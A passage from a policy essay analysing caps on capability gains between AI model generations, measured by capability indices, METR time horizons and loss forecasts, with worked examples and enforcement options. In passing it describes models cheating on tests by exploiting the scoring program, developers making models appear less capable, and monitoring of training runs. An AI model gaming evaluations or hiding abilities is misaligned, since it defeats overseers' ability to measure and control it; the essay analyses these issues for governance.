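The 5-point cap assumes that a step from 150 to 155 is the same size as one from 162 to 167. In measurement theory, a scale with that property is an interval scale. Celsius is an example, because each degree is the same increase in temperature. An ordinal scale gives only the order, like places in a race. Lewis argues that measures of general AI capability are reliable only as ordinal scales, and that nobody has found the "y-axis" on which equal distances mean equal gains.

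His argument about the ECI concerns the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues chose it because it is simple and resembles the way benchmark scores usually rise, but other curves fit the data about as well. A curve that runs straight from 0 to 100 percent explains almost the same share of the variation in scores (0.868 against 0.864). Going from 94 to 99 percent takes the same gain in ability as going from 50 to 55 on the straight curve, but about nine times as much on the logistic curve. The size of a step therefore depends partly on which curve is chosen.

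Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the broad picture, since any reasonable curve shows models improving in roughly the same pattern. It mainly affects fine detail, such as whether one company's small upgrade was larger than another's, but an increment limit depends on that kind of detail.

Lewis worries more that the tests change along with the models. People design benchmarks to distinguish between the models they expect to see, and since 2024 many new ones have tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. He estimates that benchmarks published from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. The apparent acceleration in 2024 could therefore come partly from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. Lewis admits that this evidence is far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if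 models really had accelerated and the index had adjusted correctly for the steeper tests. If he is right, a 5-point gain in 2023 and a 5-point gain in 2026 are different amounts of progress.

Giving every question the same slope, as a Rasch model does, would solve part of the problem. One more unit of ability would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. This is a true interval scale, but only for success at answering questions. A developer could double those odds without making the AI model twice as good, or twice as dangerous, at the work the questions represent.

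One reply is that a rule needs only a convention that everyone accepts. A commenter under Lewis's essay points out that measuring temperature was no simpler. Thermometers based on different physical effects are calibrated to agree at two points, such as 0 and 100 degrees, and can differ elsewhere, yet people settled on a system and use it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* likewise notes that the physical sciences standardised their instruments and units. The ECI also has two fixed points, although every model at today's frontier scores well above the upper one.

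Licensing already relies on conventional scales. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, uses a Rasch model to check that its English test places candidates and questions on one scale, and national authorities decide whether the results satisfy the language requirements for a licence. But such a licence depends on reaching a set level, so the scale only has to put candidates in the right order. An increment limit has to compare the distances between scores, so this precedent supports a fixed ceiling better than it supports a cap on steps.

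The convention would also have to stay fixed, which the ECI does not. A regulator could freeze it by taking every benchmark's difficulty and slope from one dated edition and estimating only the ability of each new model. Old scores would then stop changing, and 5 points would mean the same improvement on the same tests for every developer. Epoch AI publishes its code, so outsiders could check the calculation. But the frozen tests would saturate within a few years, and the regulator would have to link a new set to the old one by giving both to the same models. Schools do something similar when they measure pupils' progress from one year's test to the next, and Lewis warns that different linking methods can make the same pupils' progress appear to speed up or slow down.

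An agreed scale would be enough to make the cap enforceable and let developers plan around it, but it would not show that a 5-point step is safe. Someone would still have to study the effects of previous 5-point steps and tighten the limit if the gains became more dangerous.

### Gains in one dangerous skill

A benchmark average, like an average loss over many kinds of text, can hide a large gain in one field. In a basket of 40 equally weighted benchmarks, a model could go from 40 to 90 percent on a hacking test, score the same as before on the rest, and raise its average by only 1.25 points. The ECI uses a more complex calculation but has the same weakness. Ho and colleagues assume that one number can describe a model, though they know this is not strictly true, and they say their benchmarks probably overrepresent mathematics and reasoning. The weights are also somewhat arbitrary. If someone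 splits a benchmark into two similar halves, it counts about twice as much, even though the questions are the same.

Astra illustrates the danger. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, up from the previous model's 78.5 percent, and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, up from 30.3 percent. Both benchmarks test whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage dangerous capabilities. Yet Astra's general index score was only 2 points above the best rival's and 5 points above that of GPT-5.5 Pro. A model can therefore reach a company's highest danger level for hacking within a step that the cap allows. However, the rival may have been nearly as good at hacking, in which case outside defenders had already faced some of that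 danger.

The obvious remedy is a separate cap for each field:

C(new, field) − C(reference, field) ≤ d(field)

Epoch AI publishes separate ECI scores for software engineering and mathematics. A regulator would need similar scores for hacking, biology and other fields where misuse could be disastrous, and would set a smaller d there. Good results in translation or poetry would then no longer count toward the limit. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a more detailed method that rates each task's demands on 18 dimensions and uses the results to build a profile of a model's abilities.

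Separate caps for each field would catch the leap on the hacking test that was hidden in the average. But each field has fewer tests than the general index, so its score is less certain. More fields also mean more chances of a false alarm. If measurement error pushed a harmless model over the limit 5 percent of the time in each of 18 independent fields, the model would exceed at least one cap about 60 percent of the time. The regulator could require stronger evidence before finding a breach, but it would then miss some real breaches.

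Abilities also can't be separated cleanly. AISI has observed that hacking improves along with programming and autonomous work, so a tight cap on hacking may also hold back useful programming tools unless developers can suppress the dangerous part. A list of fields covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. The commenter who suggested the basket noted that developers would have a reason to move into problems outside it, and proposed testing existing general models on each new kind of problem and using their low scores as the starting point for the limit.

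That would work once someone had noticed the new field and written a test. Until then, a general cap can still slow a broad advance that brings an unlisted ability with it. A reasonable design would therefore keep a loose cap on the general index and add tight ones for a few dangerous skills. Lewis would use even more specific measures, and for cybersecurity he suggests looking at incidents, insurance premiums and reported vulnerabilities along with test results. These concern actual harm, but most become available only once the model is in use.

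## Task length as the measure of the step

METR's tests measure AI models in units of human working time, which, unlike points on a capability index, have meaning outside the measure itself. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes skilled humans when the model completes tasks of that length at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. An increment limit on this measure could allow each new model at most double the time horizon of its reference model.

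### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out a shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

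The researchers first timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

AI models then attempted each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a scale, the researchers set a pass mark that represented human performance.

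The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same logistic curve the ECI uses, but in this formula a task's difficulty is measured by how long humans take to complete it. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero, so p is 50 percent.

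For a model with a horizon of 100 minutes and a β of 0.86, the curve predicts these results:

| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 20 minutes | 80% |
| 100 minutes | 50% |
| 500 minutes | 20% |

### Why a ratio

The natural rule is to cap the ratio of the new horizon to the reference horizon, h(new) / h(reference) ≤ r. The curve depends on the logarithm of task length, so doubling the horizon shifts the curve by the same distance whatever the starting horizon. Time, like training compute, also has a true zero, so ratios of task lengths are meaningful. A cap on the difference would work badly, because an extra hour would multiply a five-minute horizon by 13 but hardly change a 50-hour one. With r = 2, a developer would need seven generations to get from a two-hour horizon to one longer than a working month of 167 hours.

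Legislators can picture a two-hour job more easily than two points on an index. Task length also has no top score, so it can be used as long as someone can supply longer tasks. A cap that lets task length double is close in size to the cap of 5 ECI points. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80 percent horizon.

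Although hours are a familiar unit, time horizons are easy to misread. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the original paper's main authors explained that a time horizon measures the amount of continuous human labour an AI can replace, not how long the AI can work independently. A model with a 16-hour horizon might finish a 16-hour task in far less time, or fail at it within minutes. The author also thinks many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

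### A cap of 2 on METR's January figures

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows what a cap of 2 would have done on each version of the suite.

| Step | Horizons on the old suite, in minutes | Ratio | Horizons on the new suite, in minutes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | 94 to 138 | 1.5 (passes) | 121 to 214 | 1.8 (passes) |
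| Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 to 289 | 3.4 (fails) | 101 to 320 | 3.2 (fails) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 56 to 94 | 1.7 (passes) | 60 to 121 | 2.02 (fails) |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 138 to 289 | 2.1 (fails) | 214 to 320 | 1.5 (passes) |

Anthropic released other models between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a horizon of 122 minutes on the old suite, and even from that model the step to Opus 4.5 was a factor of 2.4.

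The last two steps each go from one company's model to another's, as they would under a rule that measures from the best model anywhere. In both cases the result depends on the version of the suite, even though the models were the same. METR attributes the changed estimates mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to new testing software.

The statistical method can change the result too. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier ones. An increment limit is especially sensitive to such an error because correcting it lowers the new model's score more than the reference model's. A step of 2.4 would become 1.9 if the newer model's horizon fell by the full 20 percent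 and the older model's stayed the same.

### The uncertainty of a ratio

The January estimates have wide 95 percent confidence intervals, from 74 to 201 minutes for o3 and from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. Dividing GPT-5's lowest value by o3's highest gives a ratio of 0.6, and dividing its highest by o3's lowest gives 6.5. Based on these ratios, GPT-5's task length could be shorter than o3's, or the increase could be more than three times the permitted step.

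This exaggerates the uncertainty, because both models took the same tests. Kwa and colleagues explain that tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AI. If a suite happens to contain many tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too high, but much of that error cancels when a regulator divides one horizon by another.

How much cancels depends on the correlation between the two errors. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two horizons' logarithms and ρ is their correlation, the standard error of the log ratio is

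s = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρ × s₁ × s₂)

The next table applies this to the published intervals under three hypothetical correlations. It treats the errors as symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, which is only roughly true.

| Correlation between the errors | o3 to GPT-5 (estimate 1.8) | Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 (estimate 3.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 to 4.2 | 1.3 to 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 to 3.3 | 1.6 to 6.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 to 2.5 | 2.3 to 4.4 |

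With a correlation of 0.9, Opus 4.5 clearly exceeds a cap of 2, but the result for GPT-5 is still uncertain.

A regulator would not have to guess the correlation, because it could recompute the step on many random resamples of the tasks and attempts, as with the ECI, using the same resample for both models each time. This paired estimate requires access to the old model and task-by-task results for both models on the same version of the suite, with the same harness and token budget. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

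Errors in the human times may cancel less completely. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in those times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the ratios between them would not change if all shifted equally. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If o3 were at the bottom of that range and GPT-5 at the top, the step between them would rise from 1.77 to 2.03 and exceed the limit. The analysis found the trend much more robust than the individual horizons, since the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but an increment limit depends on the individual horizons.

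### Half the time or four times in five

A rule also has to fix the success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons, though both had doubled about every seven months. The formula gives the relation between the two:

h(80%) = h(50%) / 4^(1/β)

The ratio of the two models' horizons is the same at either success rate if both models have the same β, but differs if the new model is also more consistent. Suppose the reference model's horizons are 100 minutes at 50 percent and 20 minutes at 80 percent, and the new model's are 180 and 60 minutes. The ratio is then 1.8 at 50 percent, which is within a cap of 2, and 3 at 80 percent, which exceeds it.

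The opposite can happen as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for AI agents on the company's own research tasks. From March to October 2026, their success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the middle of each range gives these rough horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Ratio |
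|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 |

These figures are rough at best, because they come from only two points per curve and the 80 percent values lie far below the shortest task in the data. But they show how the same seven months could count as much more or much less than a doubling.

Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared METR's original method, which gives each model its own β, with one that gives all models the same β. The shared β better predicted results left out of the fit on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared β, a cap of 2 gives the same result at 50 and 80 percent, which removes the need to choose between them. However, a real gain in consistency would no longer show up separately.

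The best success rate to use depends on the danger. An attacker who can retry may need only occasional success, whereas a company that leaves an AI in charge of a research project needs far more than 50 percent. METR's data cannot support a cap at very high reliability, because Kwa and colleagues did not have enough tasks to measure a 95 percent horizon with confidence. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simple alternative, in which a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, so its chance of success falls exponentially with task length. A model with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours would then have an 80 percent horizon of a little over three hours and a 99 percent horizon of about nine minutes. METR measured a larger gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons, so the half-life calculation may be optimistic about high reliability.

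### The shortage of long tasks

Task length has no upper limit in principle, but the test suite limits how long a horizon METR can measure. Of METR's 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for only five of those. Setting an upper bound on a model's horizon requires tasks that the model fails, and in February 2026 METR described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated (METR, 2026).

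*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR would say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long.

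*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's practice of leaving models with horizons above 16 hours out of the fitted trend. A cap that allows each model twice the horizon of its reference model becomes hard to enforce once the reference model passes eight hours, because the highest permitted horizon is then above 16. Opus 4.6's successor would have been allowed a horizon of up to 24 hours, where the suite could not distinguish a model within the limit from one far beyond it. Pairing the results does not solve this, because the missing information is mainly about the stronger model.

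Cheating makes the problem worse. In these tests, a model cheats if it passes without doing the work, for instance by exploiting the scoring program. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted such attempts. For Sol to stay within a cap of 2, the reference model would have needed a horizon of at least 5.7 hours, at least 35.5 hours or more than 135 hours, respectively. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. But some of those attempts could have succeeded honestly, so counting them all as failures lowers the estimate and might reward a developer whose model cheats often. A rule would have to choose one method and apply it to both models.

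METR has since added harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some have less clear-cut answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially.

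Longer tasks raise the ceiling but require considerable expert labour. If four experts each attempt a task that takes a month, the timing alone uses four months of their work. A METR author, replying to criticism in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said the team had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. A regulator would need more tasks, and promptly. METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that limited capacity can delay a measurement until well after a model's release, or prevent it.

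### Tests and real work

Critics object that the tasks differ too much from ordinary jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls them contrived and says the sample of people who set the human times was small and biased. He notes that METR itself has acknowledged several differences from real work: a program can score every task, no task involves cooperating or competing with another agent, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences.

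The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed, because experts work faster. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own software problems and found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The AI models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

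Naam compares the benchmark with AI use inside companies. He puts the 80 percent horizon at about 9 minutes for research tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The corresponding estimates on METR's scale, extrapolated from capability scores, were 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI. He argues that the gap is widening.

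A constant gap between measured and practical horizons would not matter to an increment limit, because if every horizon is 40 times too long, the ratio between two models is still correct. Kwa and colleagues offer some evidence that the gap was constant. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty and a changing environment, and found that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. Naam's data are newer and come from actual work, though they cover only two companies and depend on estimates of how long each task would have taken a person. If he is right that the gap is growing, a measured doubling now represents less than a doubling in practice, and the cap allows less practical progress than it appears to.

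Different sets of software tasks can also give different ratios. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified and found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own suite for models from 2024. A cap of 2 on METR's suite could therefore amount to a cap of about 4 on SWE-bench Verified. The difference in doubling times may come partly from how SWE-bench's annotators estimated human times.

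In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus rejects human time as a measure of difficulty altogether, and exceptions are easy to find. AI fails at some puzzles about physical objects that a person can solve in seconds, and a computer can do in a moment sums that would take a person years. Within METR's suite, however, human time is a good guide. Kwa and colleagues found that its logarithm accounted for about 83 percent of the variation between tasks in models' average success. This supports using human time to set a cap on software ability, but it provides little evidence about biology or persuasion, where the relationship could be quite different.

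The November update found such a difference for work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI systems would need good judgement, among other things, to choose research directions themselves. A model could gain that judgement without doubling its horizon on software tasks, and it would then comply with the cap.

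### One hour to two, and one month to two

Equal ratios of task length do not always mean equal gains in capability, even within the software suite. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI and compared this with how long it took people. Difficulty hardly rose with length between about 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost in line with the logarithm of time, so doublings there are closer to equal in difficulty. Their data cannot show whether that continues for tasks that take weeks or months.

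Even if every doubling were equally difficult, it would not be equally dangerous. Suppose one harmful project takes a person 20 hours, which is AISI's estimate for its simulated network attack, and another takes 500 hours, or about three working months. The METR formula, with β again at 0.86, gives these chances of success before and after each doubling:

| Doubling of the horizon | 20-hour project | 500-hour project |
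|---|---|---|
| 1 hour to 2 hours | 7% to 12% | 0.5% to 0.9% |
| 10 hours to 20 hours | 36% to 50% | 3% to 6% |
| 1 working month to 2 | 86% to 92% | 28% to 41% |

For the shorter project, the doubling from 10 to 20 hours adds the most risk, and the doubling from one month to two adds little. For the longer project, the doubling from one month to two adds by far the most risk of the three. To make each step equally risky, a regulator would have to know how long the dangerous projects are and tighten r as the horizon approached those lengths.

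Longer tasks also make it harder to catch mistakes early. Someone can check two hours of work in an afternoon, but a model that completes a two-month project may make thousands of decisions before anyone sees the result. People can reduce this risk by inspecting the work every day. Daily inspections would not change the model's time horizon, so a cap on the horizon would be equally strict however closely developers supervised the model.

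## Capabilities that can be measured only after training

A regulator can reject a training run in advance for using too much compute, but task length, benchmark scores and index points can be measured only on a model that already exists. A cap on capability therefore either relies on a forecast, which may be wrong, or takes effect after the developer has built a model that exceeds the cap. How much this matters depends on when a model becomes dangerous.

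### Danger before release and after it

Strangers can't misuse most models until release gives them access. Other harms can start earlier. Thieves can copy the weights, the model can take actions nobody authorised, and staff can use it to speed up research on its successor. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

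AI models can speed up development before they are released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI assistance. That assistance came from internal models that finished training between July and October 2026. Staff who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, though these figures come from informal polls and interviews. A cap enforced only at release would not have applied to any of those models.

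If the danger begins with internal use, the cap has to apply during training. Stored weights are dangerous only if someone runs or steals them, but reinforcement learning runs the model continually, often with tools, so the developer is using the model before it is finished. Nobody knows in advance when the model will pass the limit, so the developer has to isolate and monitor it from the start of the run. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise defines pacing by when developers build models above a given capability level, not by when they release them.

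If the danger begins with release, measuring capabilities only after training is much less of a problem, because an evaluator can test the trained model before an authority permits or blocks its release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes such a proposal by Amodei, with mandatory tests for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

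A model's capabilities can grow after release. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that users can add inference compute, better software or assets that the developer never had, such as classified data. Governments can sometimes withdraw a model after release. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to the blog post *AI #173*, which describes widespread disruption. Withdrawal works while the company runs the model on its own computers, but not once outsiders have copies of the weights.

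Even testing a finished model does not always show whether it has crossed a capability threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic later told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met that threshold. Readers cannot check most of the basis for such judgements, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

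### Forecasting from loss

One way to judge a model in advance is to extend the trend in its developer's pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses. From 2022 to early 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. After the trend broke in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

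Extending the old line six months past the break gives a fall of 0.011, while the new line gives a fall of 0.078. Under a cap of 0.05 per generation, anyone relying on the old line would have approved a model that went well over the limit.

In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that mostly public information explains the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then use the compute it had accumulated. gw offers this as the explanation that others must improve on, not as an established fact. If it is right, the company's engineers could have predicted the drop, even though a regulator with only the old losses could not.

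Even a correct forecast of a model's loss does not directly show what the model will be able to do. Loss predicts abilities more reliably under controlled conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 result in which models with the same loss had the same capabilities, even with different designs and tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. However, developers often improve a new generation of models by changing the data.

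Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On a test of everyday reasoning, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to test score when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed much better for a given loss. On a question-answering test, the same switch reversed which group looked better. A regulator that measured loss only on code, as OpenAI does, could therefore misjudge a model trained on a new mixture of data.

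### Forecasting benchmark results from smaller runs

A developer can also train several small models, record their scores on a task, and extend the curve to the planned model. The simplest version assumes that

y = a × e^(c × x) + b

where y is the score, x is the loss on a chosen text, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the small models. Lourie and colleagues' figure of 39 percent comes from an earlier study of 46 tasks, of which only 18 improved smoothly enough for this to work. Performance on the other 28 got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

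Details of the experimental set-up also mattered. A second study included ten of the same tasks and found clearly different patterns on three of them. On a test of common-sense questions, scores in one study rose and fell as models improved, while in the other they followed a clean trend. One difference between the set-ups was the number of answer choices. These failures do not show that forecasting is impossible, and Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods might overcome some of them.

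*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the histories of open-source models to predict a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

An average error of two points would be good enough for many benchmark caps. But the method needs scores from early in a run, so it is more useful for deciding whether to continue training than whether to begin. The average error can also be low even when the error on the one task that matters is large, and the published result covers ordinary benchmarks, not dangerous abilities.

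### Model families and human forecasters

Earlier models from the same developer offer a third guide. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested this approach by fitting several kinds of curve to past results and comparing how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four capability measures had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models.

In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, nostalgebraist (2024) argued that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If a company's models had been gaining 5 points every six months, the company would have forecast another 5 just before such a speedup, and its models would then have gained about 10.

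In nostalgebraist's view, Anthropic may have got its large gains from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, Anthropic could have anticipated its own break by studying OpenAI's models. But if AI assistance caused the break instead, as METR believes it mostly did, OpenAI's experience in 2024 would have given little warning.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and experienced forecasters, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post about METR's assessment, reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up work by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 that year. METR estimated a factor of about 1.9 for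 Anthropic's capability gains, although this measures results and may not be exactly what Greenblatt was forecasting.

A regulator can allow for forecasting errors by requiring the top of the forecast range, not its middle, to stay within the cap. If the cap is 5 points and forecasts can be off by 3, a developer could plan an advance of at most 2 points. This rule would reward developers for forecasting more accurately, but also for overstating their certainty. Publishing each forecast before training and scoring it afterwards would reveal repeated underestimates.

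### Testing checkpoints during a run

A developer that cannot predict a score can measure it during training. How often it should test depends on how quickly the model can change. In the last week of a 38-day pretraining run, like Microsoft's, total compute grows by 23 percent. That adds about 0.8 ECI points, based on Ho and colleagues' slope relating capability to compute. Weekly tests would be frequent enough for a 5-point cap if progress were smooth, but they could miss a sudden jump. The estimate is rough because the slope comes from finished models.

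Reinforcement learning can progress faster. A run that has used one day of compute will have used eight times as much a week later. Developers should therefore test at regular intervals and also after each set increase in compute, such as every doubling.

Running the tests takes much less compute than pretraining. If a model with 37 billion active parameters made ten attempts at AISI's simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens each time, it would need about 7.4 × 10^19 FLOP, assuming two operations per active parameter for each token. That is about 0.002 percent of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP estimated for DeepSeek-R1-0528's pretraining. Long contexts would raise the percentage, but it would probably still be small.

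Preparing the checkpoint costs far more. A model fresh from pretraining often cannot follow instructions or use tools well, so a fair test may require post-training a copy first. In Epoch AI's round figures for a reasoning model, pretraining costs $20 million and post-training costs $2 million. Fully post-training ten checkpoints would therefore cost as much as pretraining. A shorter, cheaper version would reveal less. The developer also has to choose between pausing the run until the results arrive and letting the model advance beyond the version being tested.

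Pretraining checkpoints are a particularly poor guide to a model's final capabilities when most of the gains come after pretraining, as they did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Testing during post-training can measure much of this later improvement, but the final version may still differ, perhaps only slightly, from the last one tested. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) guesses from the models' dates that two of Anthropic's internal models each share pretraining with a public one. The two models in each pair are 1.6 to 1.7 points apart on Anthropic's own index, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. Checkpoint tests also cannot measure other improvements that follow training, such as better tools.

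### When a finished model exceeds the cap

Mandatory tests have little force unless the results have consequences, as thezvi objects. The most severe consequence is deleting the model. Deletion removes the immediate danger and gives developers a strong reason to stay well below the limit, but it also gives them a strong reason not to look too closely for abilities that would lead to it. A developer that knows how it built the model can also build it again, perhaps more cheaply.

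Locking away the weights of a model that exceeds the limit avoids wasting the investment and lets safety researchers study the model under supervision. It also lets a developer train far beyond the limit and wait for the reference to rise. Suppose the limit is 5 points, the reference model scores 150 and the new one scores 158. If the developer releases another model at 155, the locked model is only 3 points above the new reference and becomes legal without any change. To prevent this, a rule could require new tests and a waiting period before anyone unlocks the model. The stored weights could still be stolen while they are locked away.

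Holding back a release hurts the developer less, because its own staff can keep using the model. Limiting only release therefore favors companies that keep their best systems for internal research, where some of the danger may lie. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research addresses this, but safety research is exempt, and the company decides which work qualifies. The commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check such limits, or confirm that a postponed training run was ever planned for its original date.

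Every form of restraint can also create an overhang. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers would keep discovering better methods that a cap stopped them from using. If a rival stole those methods, or the cap were lifted, progress could catch up very quickly. They still favour a cap, because the benefit of the delay may outweigh the harm of the later acceleration, and because regulators could lift the cap gradually.

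A developer could instead train a weaker version that complies. This preserves some commercial value, but the stronger model still exists unless the developer deletes it. The developer also has an incentive to make the weaker version look less capable than it is. Larsen and colleagues describe training data that could raise a model's perplexity in ways that are hard to undo. They want auditors to inspect the data and retrain models to look for hidden abilities.

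The mildest response is to subtract the excess from the next step. If the limit is d and the model gains s, with s greater than d, then

next allowance = d − (s − d)

If the limit is 5 and a model gains 8, the excess of 3 is subtracted from the next generation's allowance, leaving 2. The total gain after two generations is then 10, the same as two steps of 5. Under this rule, honest forecasting errors do little harm to the long-run limit, and a developer has less reason to hide a small excess. But a developer in a race may willingly accept a smaller allowance later in exchange for a larger gain now, and the large jump has still happened. Subtracting twice the excess would discourage this. An excess of 3 would reduce the next allowance by 6, to −1, so the next model would have to be slightly weaker than its reference. If an excess is large enough to be dangerous in itself, subtraction is too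 lenient, and the rule would also need to require the developer to lock the model away.

### GPT-6 Astra, August to November 2026

On 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that level if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a broad goal. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High.

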